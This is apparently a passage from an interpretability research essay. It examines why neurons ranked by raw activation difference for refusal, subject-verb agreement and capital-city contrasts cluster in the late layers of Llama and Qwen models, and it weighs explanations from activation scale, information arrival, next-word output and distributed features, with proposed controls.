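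Massive activations complicate measurements of the residual stream, but they probably don't cause the late-layer concentration. They occur mainly in the stream, while the layer counts come from ranking MLP neurons. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found the largest activation in the stream in 22 of 24 open models. A nearly constant value also disappears when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. Even a value specific to question marks would cancel in the refusal contrast, because four of the eight prompts on each side end in a question mark. Herring and colleagues also exclude neurons that are highly active on almost any prompt. If scale explains the concentration, ordinary variation from prompt to prompt is a more likely cause.

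### From a longer stream to larger neuron activations

A pre-norm layer rescales its input, so doubling the length of the residual stream doesn't change what the next MLP receives. McClendon and colleagues note that a layer's computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length. Csordás and colleagues add that, before training, the outputs of early and late layers have the same expected length. So if neurons in late layers have larger activations, training must have made them larger.

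Training can lengthen an MLP's output by increasing the gains (learned numbers that multiply each coordinate just after the rescaling), the neurons' input weights (w_gate and w_in), or their output weights (w_out). Larger gains or input weights increase the neurons' activations, but larger output weights leave them unchanged and so wouldn't affect the ranking.

Most developers train with weight decay, which discourages large weights by continually shrinking them, but they usually exempt the gains. Franke and colleagues therefore suspect that the gains make late layers' outputs larger.

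In a gated MLP, a small increase in the gains can raise a neuron's activation substantially, because it enlarges both of the products that determine the activation. If all the gains rise by half, the activation of the neuron from the earlier example, with gate and input products of 3 and 2, rises from about 5.7 to about 13.4, which is 2.3 times as large. If the gate product is −3 instead, the same change moves the activation closer to zero, from −0.28 to −0.15. But the activations of strongly active neurons, which are the most likely to reach the top of the ranking, grow roughly with the square of the gain, so a gain only about 1.7 times as large triples them.

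*LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examined the gains of 16 models from nine families. In Llama 2 7B, the average gain before the MLP rises almost steadily with depth, and about 99% of the coordinates follow the same path. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B show a similar rise, but Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 7B don't clearly show one. Of the two model families in the layer counts, the evidence supports the fourth step for Llama but not for Qwen2.5. Both families show late-layer concentration, so rising gains are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the models with measured gains are larger than the two in the layer counts, and smaller models may differ.

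Gains alone can't settle the question, because a neuron's input depends on the gains multiplied by the reading weights, and a late layer could have larger gains but correspondingly smaller weights. Some indirect evidence comes from models that use Layer-Norm Scaling, which divides the rescaled input to layer ℓ by √(ℓ+1) to keep late outputs small. Srivastava and Kanan report that the gains these models learn largely undo the division, which suggests that training favours larger inputs in late layers than the design provides.

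Measuring the neurons' activations directly would avoid this problem. Researchers often do this when working on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, because one huge value makes the rounding of all the others less precise. In Llama 2 7B, *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) found neuron activations above 1,000 in the second and second-to-last layers, and large values at several tokens in the last layer. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also found the extreme values in a few early and late layers, mostly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops.

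*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in a 40-layer Llama model, massive activations in the middle layers came from earlier layers through the residual stream, but those in the last two layers originated in those layers. Gated MLPs may contribute to these extremes. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026) cites earlier work showing that multiplying their two matrix products amplifies spikes in a neuron's activation.

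The quantisation results show that late layers can produce unusually large activations, but so can the second layer, and few of the selected neurons in Llama-3.2-1B come from early layers. Extreme values at particular tokens also don't show how much a typical neuron varies between prompts at the final position. The rise in average absolute activation reported in *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* is more relevant evidence. There appears to be no published measurement of the spread of neuron activations in each layer of Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen2.5-3B. The fourth step of the argument is plausible for Llama and uncertain for Qwen2.5.

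### A contrast with no content

If activations do vary more in late layers, the effect on the ranking can be very large. Suppose a model has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons, like Llama-3.2-1B, and its activations vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 in the first 13 layers and 3 in the last three. Someone shuffles the labels of 16 prompts, so that the two groups of eight differ only by chance, and ranks all the neurons by the raw difference between the groups.

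A neuron's difference has half the standard deviation of its activation, as calculated earlier, so the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first 13 layers and 1.5 in the last three. If the activations are normally distributed, about 200 of the 24,576 neurons in the last three layers differ by more than 4.0 in either direction. In the first 13 layers, a difference of 4.0 is eight standard deviations from zero, so we would expect none that large among the 106,496 neurons there. All 200 selected neurons are therefore in the last three layers, even though there is no real difference to detect.

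Dividing each difference by its layer's standard deviation removes the effect. Every neuron is then equally likely to be selected, and the last three layers' expected share of selected neurons falls to 3/16, or 18.75%.

The explanation could hold with less than a threefold difference in spread. In the instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B, the last three layers hold about 85% of the selected neurons on average. Under the same assumptions, pure noise would produce that share if late activations varied only 1.34 times as much as early ones. Such a small difference is enough because the ranking selects from the far tail, where a slightly wider spread produces many more extreme values. In a gated MLP, gains about 16% higher could be enough. Real activations have heavier tails than a normal distribution, and neurons within a layer differ in scale, so the true ratio would probably have to be larger.

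Gradual growth is a more realistic assumption than a sudden jump after the 13th layer. Suppose the spread of each layer's activations is proportional to the length of the stream its MLP reads, and that the stream follows the square-root rule. Noise alone would then put about 70% of the 200 neurons in the last three layers and 12% in L12. The refusal count for the instruct model has 87% in the last three layers and 3% in L12. Gradual growth could account for most of the concentration in Llama, but not for how abruptly it begins. The abrupt start would require activations to become much more variable around L13, or another cause unrelated to scale.

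### Controls

Shuffling the labels is the control that takes the least compute, because it reuses the recorded activations. Each shuffled group should contain four harmful and four benign prompts, so that the real contrast cancels. With eight prompts of each kind, there are 4,900 ways to do this. If the shuffled lists are as concentrated in late layers as the real one, the concentration isn't evidence about refusal.

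The sizes of the differences matter as well as their layers. In the null example, the smallest difference on the list is about 4.0. If the smallest difference on the real list were 4.2, chance could account for much of that list. If it were 8, most of the listed neurons would respond to something that differs between the groups, though the ranking could still favour neurons with large activations.

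Using more prompts reduces noise but doesn't change where it is concentrated. With 100 prompts per side, the cut-off in the null example falls from 4.0 to about 1.1, so a neuron in an early layer with a true difference of 2 would make the list. The share of late neurons in a shuffled list would still be 100%, because all accidental differences shrink by the same factor. Herring and colleagues already used 100 prompts per side to select neurons for their main refusal benchmark. Counting those neurons by layer would show how much of the pattern depends on the small prompt sets.

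To correct for scale, one can divide each neuron's difference by its own standard deviation:

d = (mean on positive prompts − mean on negative prompts) / standard deviation within groups

This measure, Cohen's d, needs more than eight prompts per side. With only eight, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a fifth, and neurons whose variation happens to be underestimated rank too high. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole layer is more stable, but doesn't account for differences in scale between neurons in the same layer.

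*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) ranked neurons in the 64-layer QwQ-32B by Cohen's d. The top 1,000 were spread across many layers, with 58% in L32 to L52 and the largest number in L40. The scale-free ranking in *Tripwire* also peaked well before the final layers. Both results would be expected if larger activations produce much of the late-layer concentration, but the models, prompts and positions differ from those in the layer counts. A direct test would apply the raw and standardised rankings to the same recordings.

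### Models that normalise differently

Some models use other methods to control the size of the residual stream or of the layers' outputs. If the explanation from measurement is right, these models should show different amounts of late-layer concentration.

| What the design rescales | Examples | Expected size of late neurons' activations |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer's input | Llama, Qwen2.5 | Larger where gains or reading weights grow |
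| Each layer's output | OLMo 2 | Larger, because MLPs read the growing stream directly |
| Both | Gemma 2, GLM-4, Beam | No need to be larger |
| Outputs and stream, with limits on the weights | anGPT | Similar at all depths |
| Both, with gains set by depth | LayerRoPE | Possibly smaller, although the stream is longer |

The effect should be strongest in OLMo 2, because its MLPs take the residual stream as input without rescaling it first. Doubling the length of the residual stream vector can therefore make a strongly active neuron's activation about four times as large, unless the weights compensate.

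Gemma 2 normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. Tripling the activation of every neuron in a layer would therefore not change what the MLP adds, so a late layer can't add more by having larger activations. It can add more through the gains applied after this normalisation, which Srivastava and Kanan found grow with depth. The gains before the MLP also vary with depth, though less strongly, so they could still make late activations somewhat larger.

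Beam, a 52-layer mixture-of-experts model from the AI company Reflection, normalises outputs and also rescales the stream. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the stream after n attention and MLP outputs is

x_n = (h_1 + … + h_n) / √n

The division keeps the stream's size roughly constant if the contributions are independent and equally large. But it shrinks old and new contributions alike, so each new one is as small relative to the rest as it would be in an ordinary sum. Keeping the stream's size constant therefore doesn't by itself give late layers less reason to write more. In Beam, normalising the outputs removes the advantage of larger activations. Figliolia and Millidge's design also fixes the length of each output, then uses separate learned quantities to set how far the layer moves the stream. In their experiments, the streams of standard models grew up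 to 120 times as long.

The anGPT design from Franke and colleagues would allow a cleaner test. It has no gains before the MLP, limits the length of each neuron's reading weights to 1, and keeps the residual stream close to a fixed length, so neuron activations have little room to be larger in late layers than in early ones. A strong late-layer concentration in anGPT would be hard to attribute to activation size.

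LayerRoPE separates the length of the stream from the size of the activations. It replaces each layer's own input and output gains with shared gains that vary with depth. Models trained this way scale down the layers' inputs and scale up their outputs. At 1.3 billion parameters, the stream ends with four times the variance of an ordinary pre-norm model's. The input reduction is partly built in, because training starts from a schedule that decreases with depth. But if late-layer concentration came from larger activations, it should weaken in these models even though their streams are longer.

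No one appears to have ranked neurons by raw difference in any of these designs. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 are the easiest to test, because both are public and come in sizes similar to those of models researchers have already studied.

### Whether the raw size matters to the model

Correcting for scale can also remove real information about how much a neuron affects later layers. Suppose a neuron averages 0.010 on one group of prompts and 0.012 on the other, with almost no variation within groups. It separates the groups perfectly and ranks near the top by Cohen's d, but unless its output weights are very large, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Later layers respond to what a neuron adds, so a large raw difference may be a better guide to its effect on them.

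In Pythia-1b's agreement circuit, Yao and colleagues found that one neuron in layer 14 averages −0.06 after singular subjects and 2.88 after plural ones, while another averages 1.67 after singular subjects and −0.05 after plural ones. Both neurons directly affect the choice of verb, so these large differences are not just an effect of scale.

How far this defends the raw ranking depends on whether the neuron's output affects the logits directly or through later layers. The final rescaling divides everything in the stream by the same number, so a vector added in L2 has the same direct effect on the logits as an identical one added in L15. Direct effects therefore need no correction for depth. Effects through later layers depend on the vector's length relative to the stream's. Figliolia and Millidge point out that the same addition can greatly change the direction of a short stream but barely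 change that of a long one. If a late neuron's activation is three times as large as an early one's and its stream is three times as long, the two have about the same influence on the next layer, given equal output weights. The raw ranking would still treat the late neuron's difference as three times as important.

This defence also doesn't solve the problem of noise. In the shuffled example, later layers respond to the 200 selected neurons on every prompt, and some of those neurons may strongly affect the next word, but they are still unrelated to the contrast. A large effect on the output and a reliable difference between two kinds of prompt are separate properties, and with eight prompts per side, the raw ranking can't show whether a neuron has both.

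How much a neuron adds to the residual stream depends on both its activation and the length of its output weight vector, w_out. Multiplying each difference in activation by this length would give a fairer ranking of direct effects. If late neurons still dominated the ranking, and the differences held up with more prompts, the concentration in late layers would reflect how much those neurons contribute to the output and not just the size of their activations.

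## Explanation from function: late layers produce the next word

If late neurons still respond most to the contrast after every correction for scale, three other explanations based on what the layers do could account for the concentration.

According to the arrival explanation, early neurons are missing from the counts because neurons at the final position can't respond to a difference until attention has brought it there.

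The output explanation starts from the last layers, which raise the scores of some words and lower those of others. Prompts that call for different words ("are" or "is", "Paris" or "Rome", a refusal or a recipe) therefore produce different activations there, whatever the prompts are about.

The spread explanation is that early layers may seem to lack neurons that tell content apart because they spread the difference across many neurons. A layer can shift the residual stream by 3 in some direction with one neuron whose activation differs by 3 between the two kinds of prompt, or with 100 neurons whose activations each differ by 0.03 (if every neuron's output vector has length 1 and points in that direction). A ranking of single neurons would miss the 100, even though together they change the stream as much as the one neuron does.

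### How late the information would have to arrive

The layer where attention delivers the difference doesn't explain the layer counts well by itself. If attention delivered it in L8 of Llama-3.2-1B, and the responding neurons were equally common in L8 to L15, the last three layers would hold 3/8 of them, or 37.5%. In the instruct model, those layers hold 82.5% to 87%. Delivery in L12 would give 75% and in L13 100%, so all three contrasts would have to arrive in one of those two layers to come close to the observed shares.

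In Qwen2.5-3B, no delivery layer explains the distribution of selected neurons. For refusal, L27 to L32 have about 12 selected neurons each, and the last three layers have about 39 each. Their number rises well after the information has arrived, so something else must contribute to the increase.

The layer counts leave out neurons at earlier tokens, which helps explain why early-layer neurons are missing from them. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on web text and found the MLP neuron in each layer that contributed most to the score of the correct next word. In layer 0, that neuron was at an earlier token more than half of the time, and this became less common in later layers.

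### The two halves of Llama 3.1 70B

The broadest evidence for the output explanation comes from Csordás and colleagues, who studied the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school mathematics problems. They first measured each layer's relative contribution, the length of what it adds divided by the length of the stream it adds to:

relative contribution = ‖h_next − h‖ / ‖h‖

This stayed fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The drop was largest for attention. The direction of the contributions changed at about the same point: layers in much of the first half tended to write against the stream, which removes some of its content, while layers after the middle tended to write along it, which strengthens its existing content.

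In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved that a transformer's accuracy can depend entirely on a layer that barely changes the stream's direction, because later layers can amplify a small change. Removing one such layer, about halfway through the open model OLMo, cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

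But Csordás and colleagues also tested directly how much each layer matters, by skipping one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had much less effect on what later layers contributed than skipping one in the first half, but about as much effect on the model's predictions. The late layers therefore matter for the output, although they build little on one another's results.

They then skipped each layer only at tokens up to a randomly chosen position, and measured the effect only on the tokens after that position. Skipping a layer in the second half had hardly any effect on these later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Most of what a late layer does at a token therefore contributes to the prediction made at that token, as the output explanation requires.

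This result doesn't show when information arrives, because a head in a late layer can still read what an early layer wrote. To test when it arrives, Csordás and colleagues replaced the residual stream at a single token, after a given layer, with an uninformative average. If later heads still used that token, the answer should change. On an arithmetic question, erasing a token affected the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B until about the middle of the model and had very little effect after that. The boundary was less clear on a question that required combining two facts.

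If the same timing holds in Llama-3.2-1B, the information reaches the final position by about L8, too early for its arrival to explain a concentration at L13. But these results come from individual prompts, and timing varies between models and tasks. For example, the main attention head for agreement in Pythia-1b is much closer to the output.

Csordás and colleagues found that harder mathematics problems, and questions that combined more facts, didn't shift the work to later layers. If late layers do much the same job on every prompt, we would expect similar profiles for agreement, capitals and refusal. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model, and the maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. This suggests that an output stage takes up a similar fraction of a deeper model, and so more layers. Consistent with this,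 the selected neurons occupy more layers in Qwen2.5-3B than in Llama-3.2-1B, but the maps come from a single pair of models.

Llama 3.1 70B kept the division between its two halves after instruction tuning. The division was weaker in Qwen3 8B and 14B. But Qwen3 32B used all its layers and apparently started to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40 of 64. In a model like that, the late arrival of this information could explain more of any concentration of content differences in the late layers.

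The division at the middle also comes too early to explain the counts by itself. The second half of Llama-3.2-1B begins at L8, but L12 still has fewer selected neurons than it would if they were spread evenly across the layers. The renewed rise in the last few layers of the 70B model matches the counts more closely.

### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

Csordás and colleagues checked their account of the second half with the logit lens, a technique that an online writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats the stream after some layer as though it were the final one:

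lens(h) = W_U · norm(h)

Here norm is the model's last rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding matrix. A softmax turns the result into probabilities Q, which one can compare with the model's actual prediction P by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P, Q) = sum over words w of P(w) × log( P(w) / Q(w) )

If the model's final output gives "are" 90% and "is" 10%, and the lens gives each 50% halfway through the model, the divergence is 0.37. It falls to zero when the two agree. In Llama 3.1 70B, the divergence began to fall around the middle of the model, where the lens's five most probable words also began to match the final top five.

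Like the refusal evidence score, which relies on the same kind of reading, the lens can miss an answer that a middle layer holds in another form, so the answer may seem to appear later than it does. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used a corrected version, the tuned lens:

tuned lens(h) = lens(A_ℓ · h + b_ℓ)

Researchers fit the matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ separately for each layer ℓ so that the reading matches the final prediction as closely as possible. This makes early readings more reliable, but it can also make the answer appear too early because the fitted map, like any probe, can pick up a clue to the answer before the model has turned that clue into a word.

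In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early predictions had changed by the final layer. Articles, prepositions and punctuation tended to become the top prediction earlier than nouns, verbs and adjectives. If the output explanation is right, contrasts between two prepositions should show up in earlier layers than contrasts between two nouns.

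Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on a lens. They copied the activations at the answer position from a question with the answers "positive" and "negative" into a multiple-choice question with the answers A to D. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they copied activations at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so beyond a transition layer. The tuned lens put the transition in nearly the same place, usually in the first half of the model. The model thus determines the set of possible answers well before it finishes selecting one.

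### Stages of inference

Researchers had proposed a late output stage before any of this work. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy, except when the change involved the first layer or, in Pythia, the last. From this and other measurements, which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, they proposed four overlapping stages:

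1. The first layers join pieces of words and names into whole units.
2. Layers up to about the middle build features of the text, with little progress towards a prediction.
3. After the middle, many neurons together turn those features into candidate words.
4. The last layers remove features and words that no longer fit.

Lad and colleagues' evidence for the third and fourth stages doesn't depend on activation size, because they classified neurons using only the model's weights. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix gives its direct effect on the logit of every word. They called a neuron a prediction neuron if it strongly raises the logits of a few words, and a suppression neuron if it strongly lowers the logits of a few. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the model, were most common at about 85% of its depth, and then became rarer. Suppression neurons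 outnumbered them in the final layers.

In a 16-layer model, 85% of the depth is about L13, where the concentration of selected neurons in Llama-3.2-1B begins. Most of the model's selected neurons are in L14 and L15, where suppression neurons should be most common, so many of them may lower the scores of words that don't fit. One could check this using only the weights of the 200 neurons. The stages are averages over a million tokens of text, and none of the models studied came from the Llama or Qwen families.

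Lad and colleagues also found that MLP outputs had the largest norm in the final layers of all 11 models they measured. This fits the output explanation, since late layers need large outputs to determine the next word, but it fits the explanation from measurement equally well.

Later work has described the first stage more precisely. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) showed that some of the joining of word pieces can be seen in a model's weights without running the model. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to trace the process to layer 1 of Llama 2 7B. Across twelve models, the process took 1 to 5 layers in those that encode positions by rotating queries and keys, as Llama and Qwen do, and 5 to 10 in those that learn a separate vector for each position. Information from a neighbouring token can therefore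 arrive very early, so the time it takes to arrive should delay the response much less when the words that distinguish two prompts come right before the final position.

Steering results from Herring and colleagues also suggest that the selected neurons affect wording. With these neurons set to zero, the base version of Llama-3.2-1B stopped repeating the question about picking a lock and began, "Lock picking is a skill that can be learned". Across base models, steering changed the topic or phrasing but never produced a refusal. Neurons that help choose words would have this effect, but the examples don't include the same intervention on random late neurons.

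### Features shared among early neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) provide the main evidence for the spread explanation in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. In seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained probes to detect more than 100 properties of text from only a few neurons at a time. Some neurons in early layers responded to the phrase "social security" but not to either word alone. Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, but adding the activations of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

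A layer that shares neurons like this can represent more features than it has neurons. Gurnee and colleagues calculated that efficient sharing should produce large input weights and strongly negative biases, and they found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers. (The MLPs of Llama and Qwen2.5 have no biases, so they can't be checked the same way.) They also found neurons in middle layers that seemed to respond to a single property, such as French text.

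But a neuron shared between features can still respond strongly to each one. Many individual early neurons distinguished a compound from its separate words almost perfectly, and such neurons could rank highly in a contrast between the two. Early neurons would be kept off the list if each one showed only a small difference, but the study doesn't show that this is typical. The early neurons in Pythia-1b's agreement circuit are a counterexample. That circuit needed far fewer neurons at the subject as training went on, so the amount of spread across neurons depends on how long a model has trained.

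Information is spread across neurons in late layers too. Lad and colleagues trained probes on prediction neurons in GPT-2 XL to tell whether the next token would be "ing", and groups of neurons did better than any single one. Setting Gurnee and colleagues' French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest Pythia model, but doing the same to a similar neuron in the largest changed it by only 0.2%. This spread would explain late-layer concentration only if it were greater in early layers. One could measure this by comparing the best single neuron in each layer with a probe that uses the whole layer.

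### A test with four sets of prompts

In the three original contrasts, the content and the next word change together. Separating them requires prompts in which one changes and the other doesn't. Subject-verb agreement offers a simple way to do this, because a verb after "did" has the same form for singular and plural subjects:

| | Same next word | Different next word |
|---|---|---|
| **Same number** | "The keys to the old cabinet" and "The keys to the new cabinet" | "The keys to the cabinet" and "Did the keys to the cabinet" |
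| **Different number** | "Did the keys to the cabinet" and "Did the key to the cabinet" | "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" |

All the prompts end in "cabinet". Each cell stands for a set of many such pairs with different nouns. "Content" here means the subject's number, since prompts with different next words have to differ in something. For each set, one would rank neurons by raw activation difference at the final position, then repeat the ranking at the subject. The explanations predict that the selected neurons lie in these layers:

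| Explanation | Same number, same word | Same number, different word | Different number, same word | Different number, different word | At "keys" and "key" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Late | Late | Late | Late | Late |
| Arrival | From the early layers on | From where "Did" arrives | From where number arrives | From where number arrives | All layers |
| Output | Not mainly late | Late | Not mainly late | Late | Late only if the predictions there differ |
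| Spread | Middle and late | Middle and late | Middle and late | Middle and late | Middle and late |

The most informative set varies grammatical number but keeps the next word the same. If the late neurons disappear from the list for this set, that strongly supports the output explanation. If they remain, the ranking at the subject can separate arrival from measurement. Information about number doesn't have to arrive from elsewhere at "keys" or "key", so a late concentration there would count against arrival. But the model also predicts the next word at that position, and it may expect "are" after "keys" and "is" after "key".

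The test needs two checks. First, the next-word predictions will never match perfectly, so the test should include only pairs whose predictions have a low KL divergence. Second, the model has no immediate use for the subject's number after "did" and may not carry it to the final position. A probe at that position would show whether it does. Without that probe, a failure to find late neurons that distinguish number could just mean that the information never got there.

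Similar prompts would work for the other contrasts. "The capital of France is a" and "The capital of Italy is a" can both continue with "city". For refusal, one could ask the same question after harmful and harmless requests, such as whether the text is in English, so that the model answers "Yes" to both.

### Partial versions of the test

No published study appears to have run all four comparisons on a pretrained language model, and Herring and colleagues report no control that holds the next word fixed. The clearest evidence on different content with the same next word comes from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), a study of small transformers trained on artificial sequences. One kind of sequence repeats a pattern of three bits. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second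 bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the model has to retain the first bit to predict the third.

An ideal predictor of these sequences would distinguish 36 states of knowledge, many of which give the same next-bit probabilities. A linear regression couldn't recover the 36 states from the stream after the last layer, but it could from the streams of all layers combined. When Shai and colleagues used another process, in which different states give different next-token probabilities, the last layer kept the states distinct. The output explanation predicts both results, because the last layer can drop a distinction that doesn't affect the next word while attention at later tokens can still read it from earlier layers.

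*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) varied meaning and output separately in another artificial language. An input such as "dark red, small circle" had to produce the label "red circle", so some inputs differed in shade but shared a label, while others shared a colour but had different labels. Similarity between activations generally matched the labels most closely near the output, though shared meaning could still be visible in earlier layers. Both studies measured residual streams in very small networks, so their results may not apply to single neurons in a model like Llama.

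Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the same word in two senses, such as "bear" in "the grizzly bear" and "couldn't bear". All of the contrasts had different next words. In the pretrained models GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, the angle between the two streams was largest in middle layers and then shrank, while the predictions read with the logit lens differed most in the final layers. Some of the angle must reflect something other than meaning, because in some pairs the clue comes after the ambiguous word, as in "The bank of the river was muddy", so the model can't use it when processing that word.

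If the angle also shrinks in the models used for the layer counts, larger differences between inputs don't explain why the late neurons in those models respond more strongly. The neurons would have to be more sensitive to the differences that remain, either because they specialise in choosing words or because their gains and input weights are larger.

### Which explanations can hold together

The four explanations are compatible. Neurons at the final position can respond only once the relevant information has arrived there, and producing the next word can then increase the number of responding neurons towards the final layers. Agreement in Llama 3.1 8B fits this pattern. The neurons in that case were selected by attribution scores, so large activations alone can't explain it.

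The output and measurement explanations may describe the same process. If late neurons do have larger activations, training may have made them larger because settling the next word requires a large addition to a residual stream whose norm is already large. So even if lists made from shuffled labels concentrate in late layers, those layers could still have a special role in output.

Spread adds the least to explaining the existing counts. At the final position, it can matter only after the information arrives, because the neurons have nothing to share before then. The subject is a better place to test it, because the number is available there from the start.
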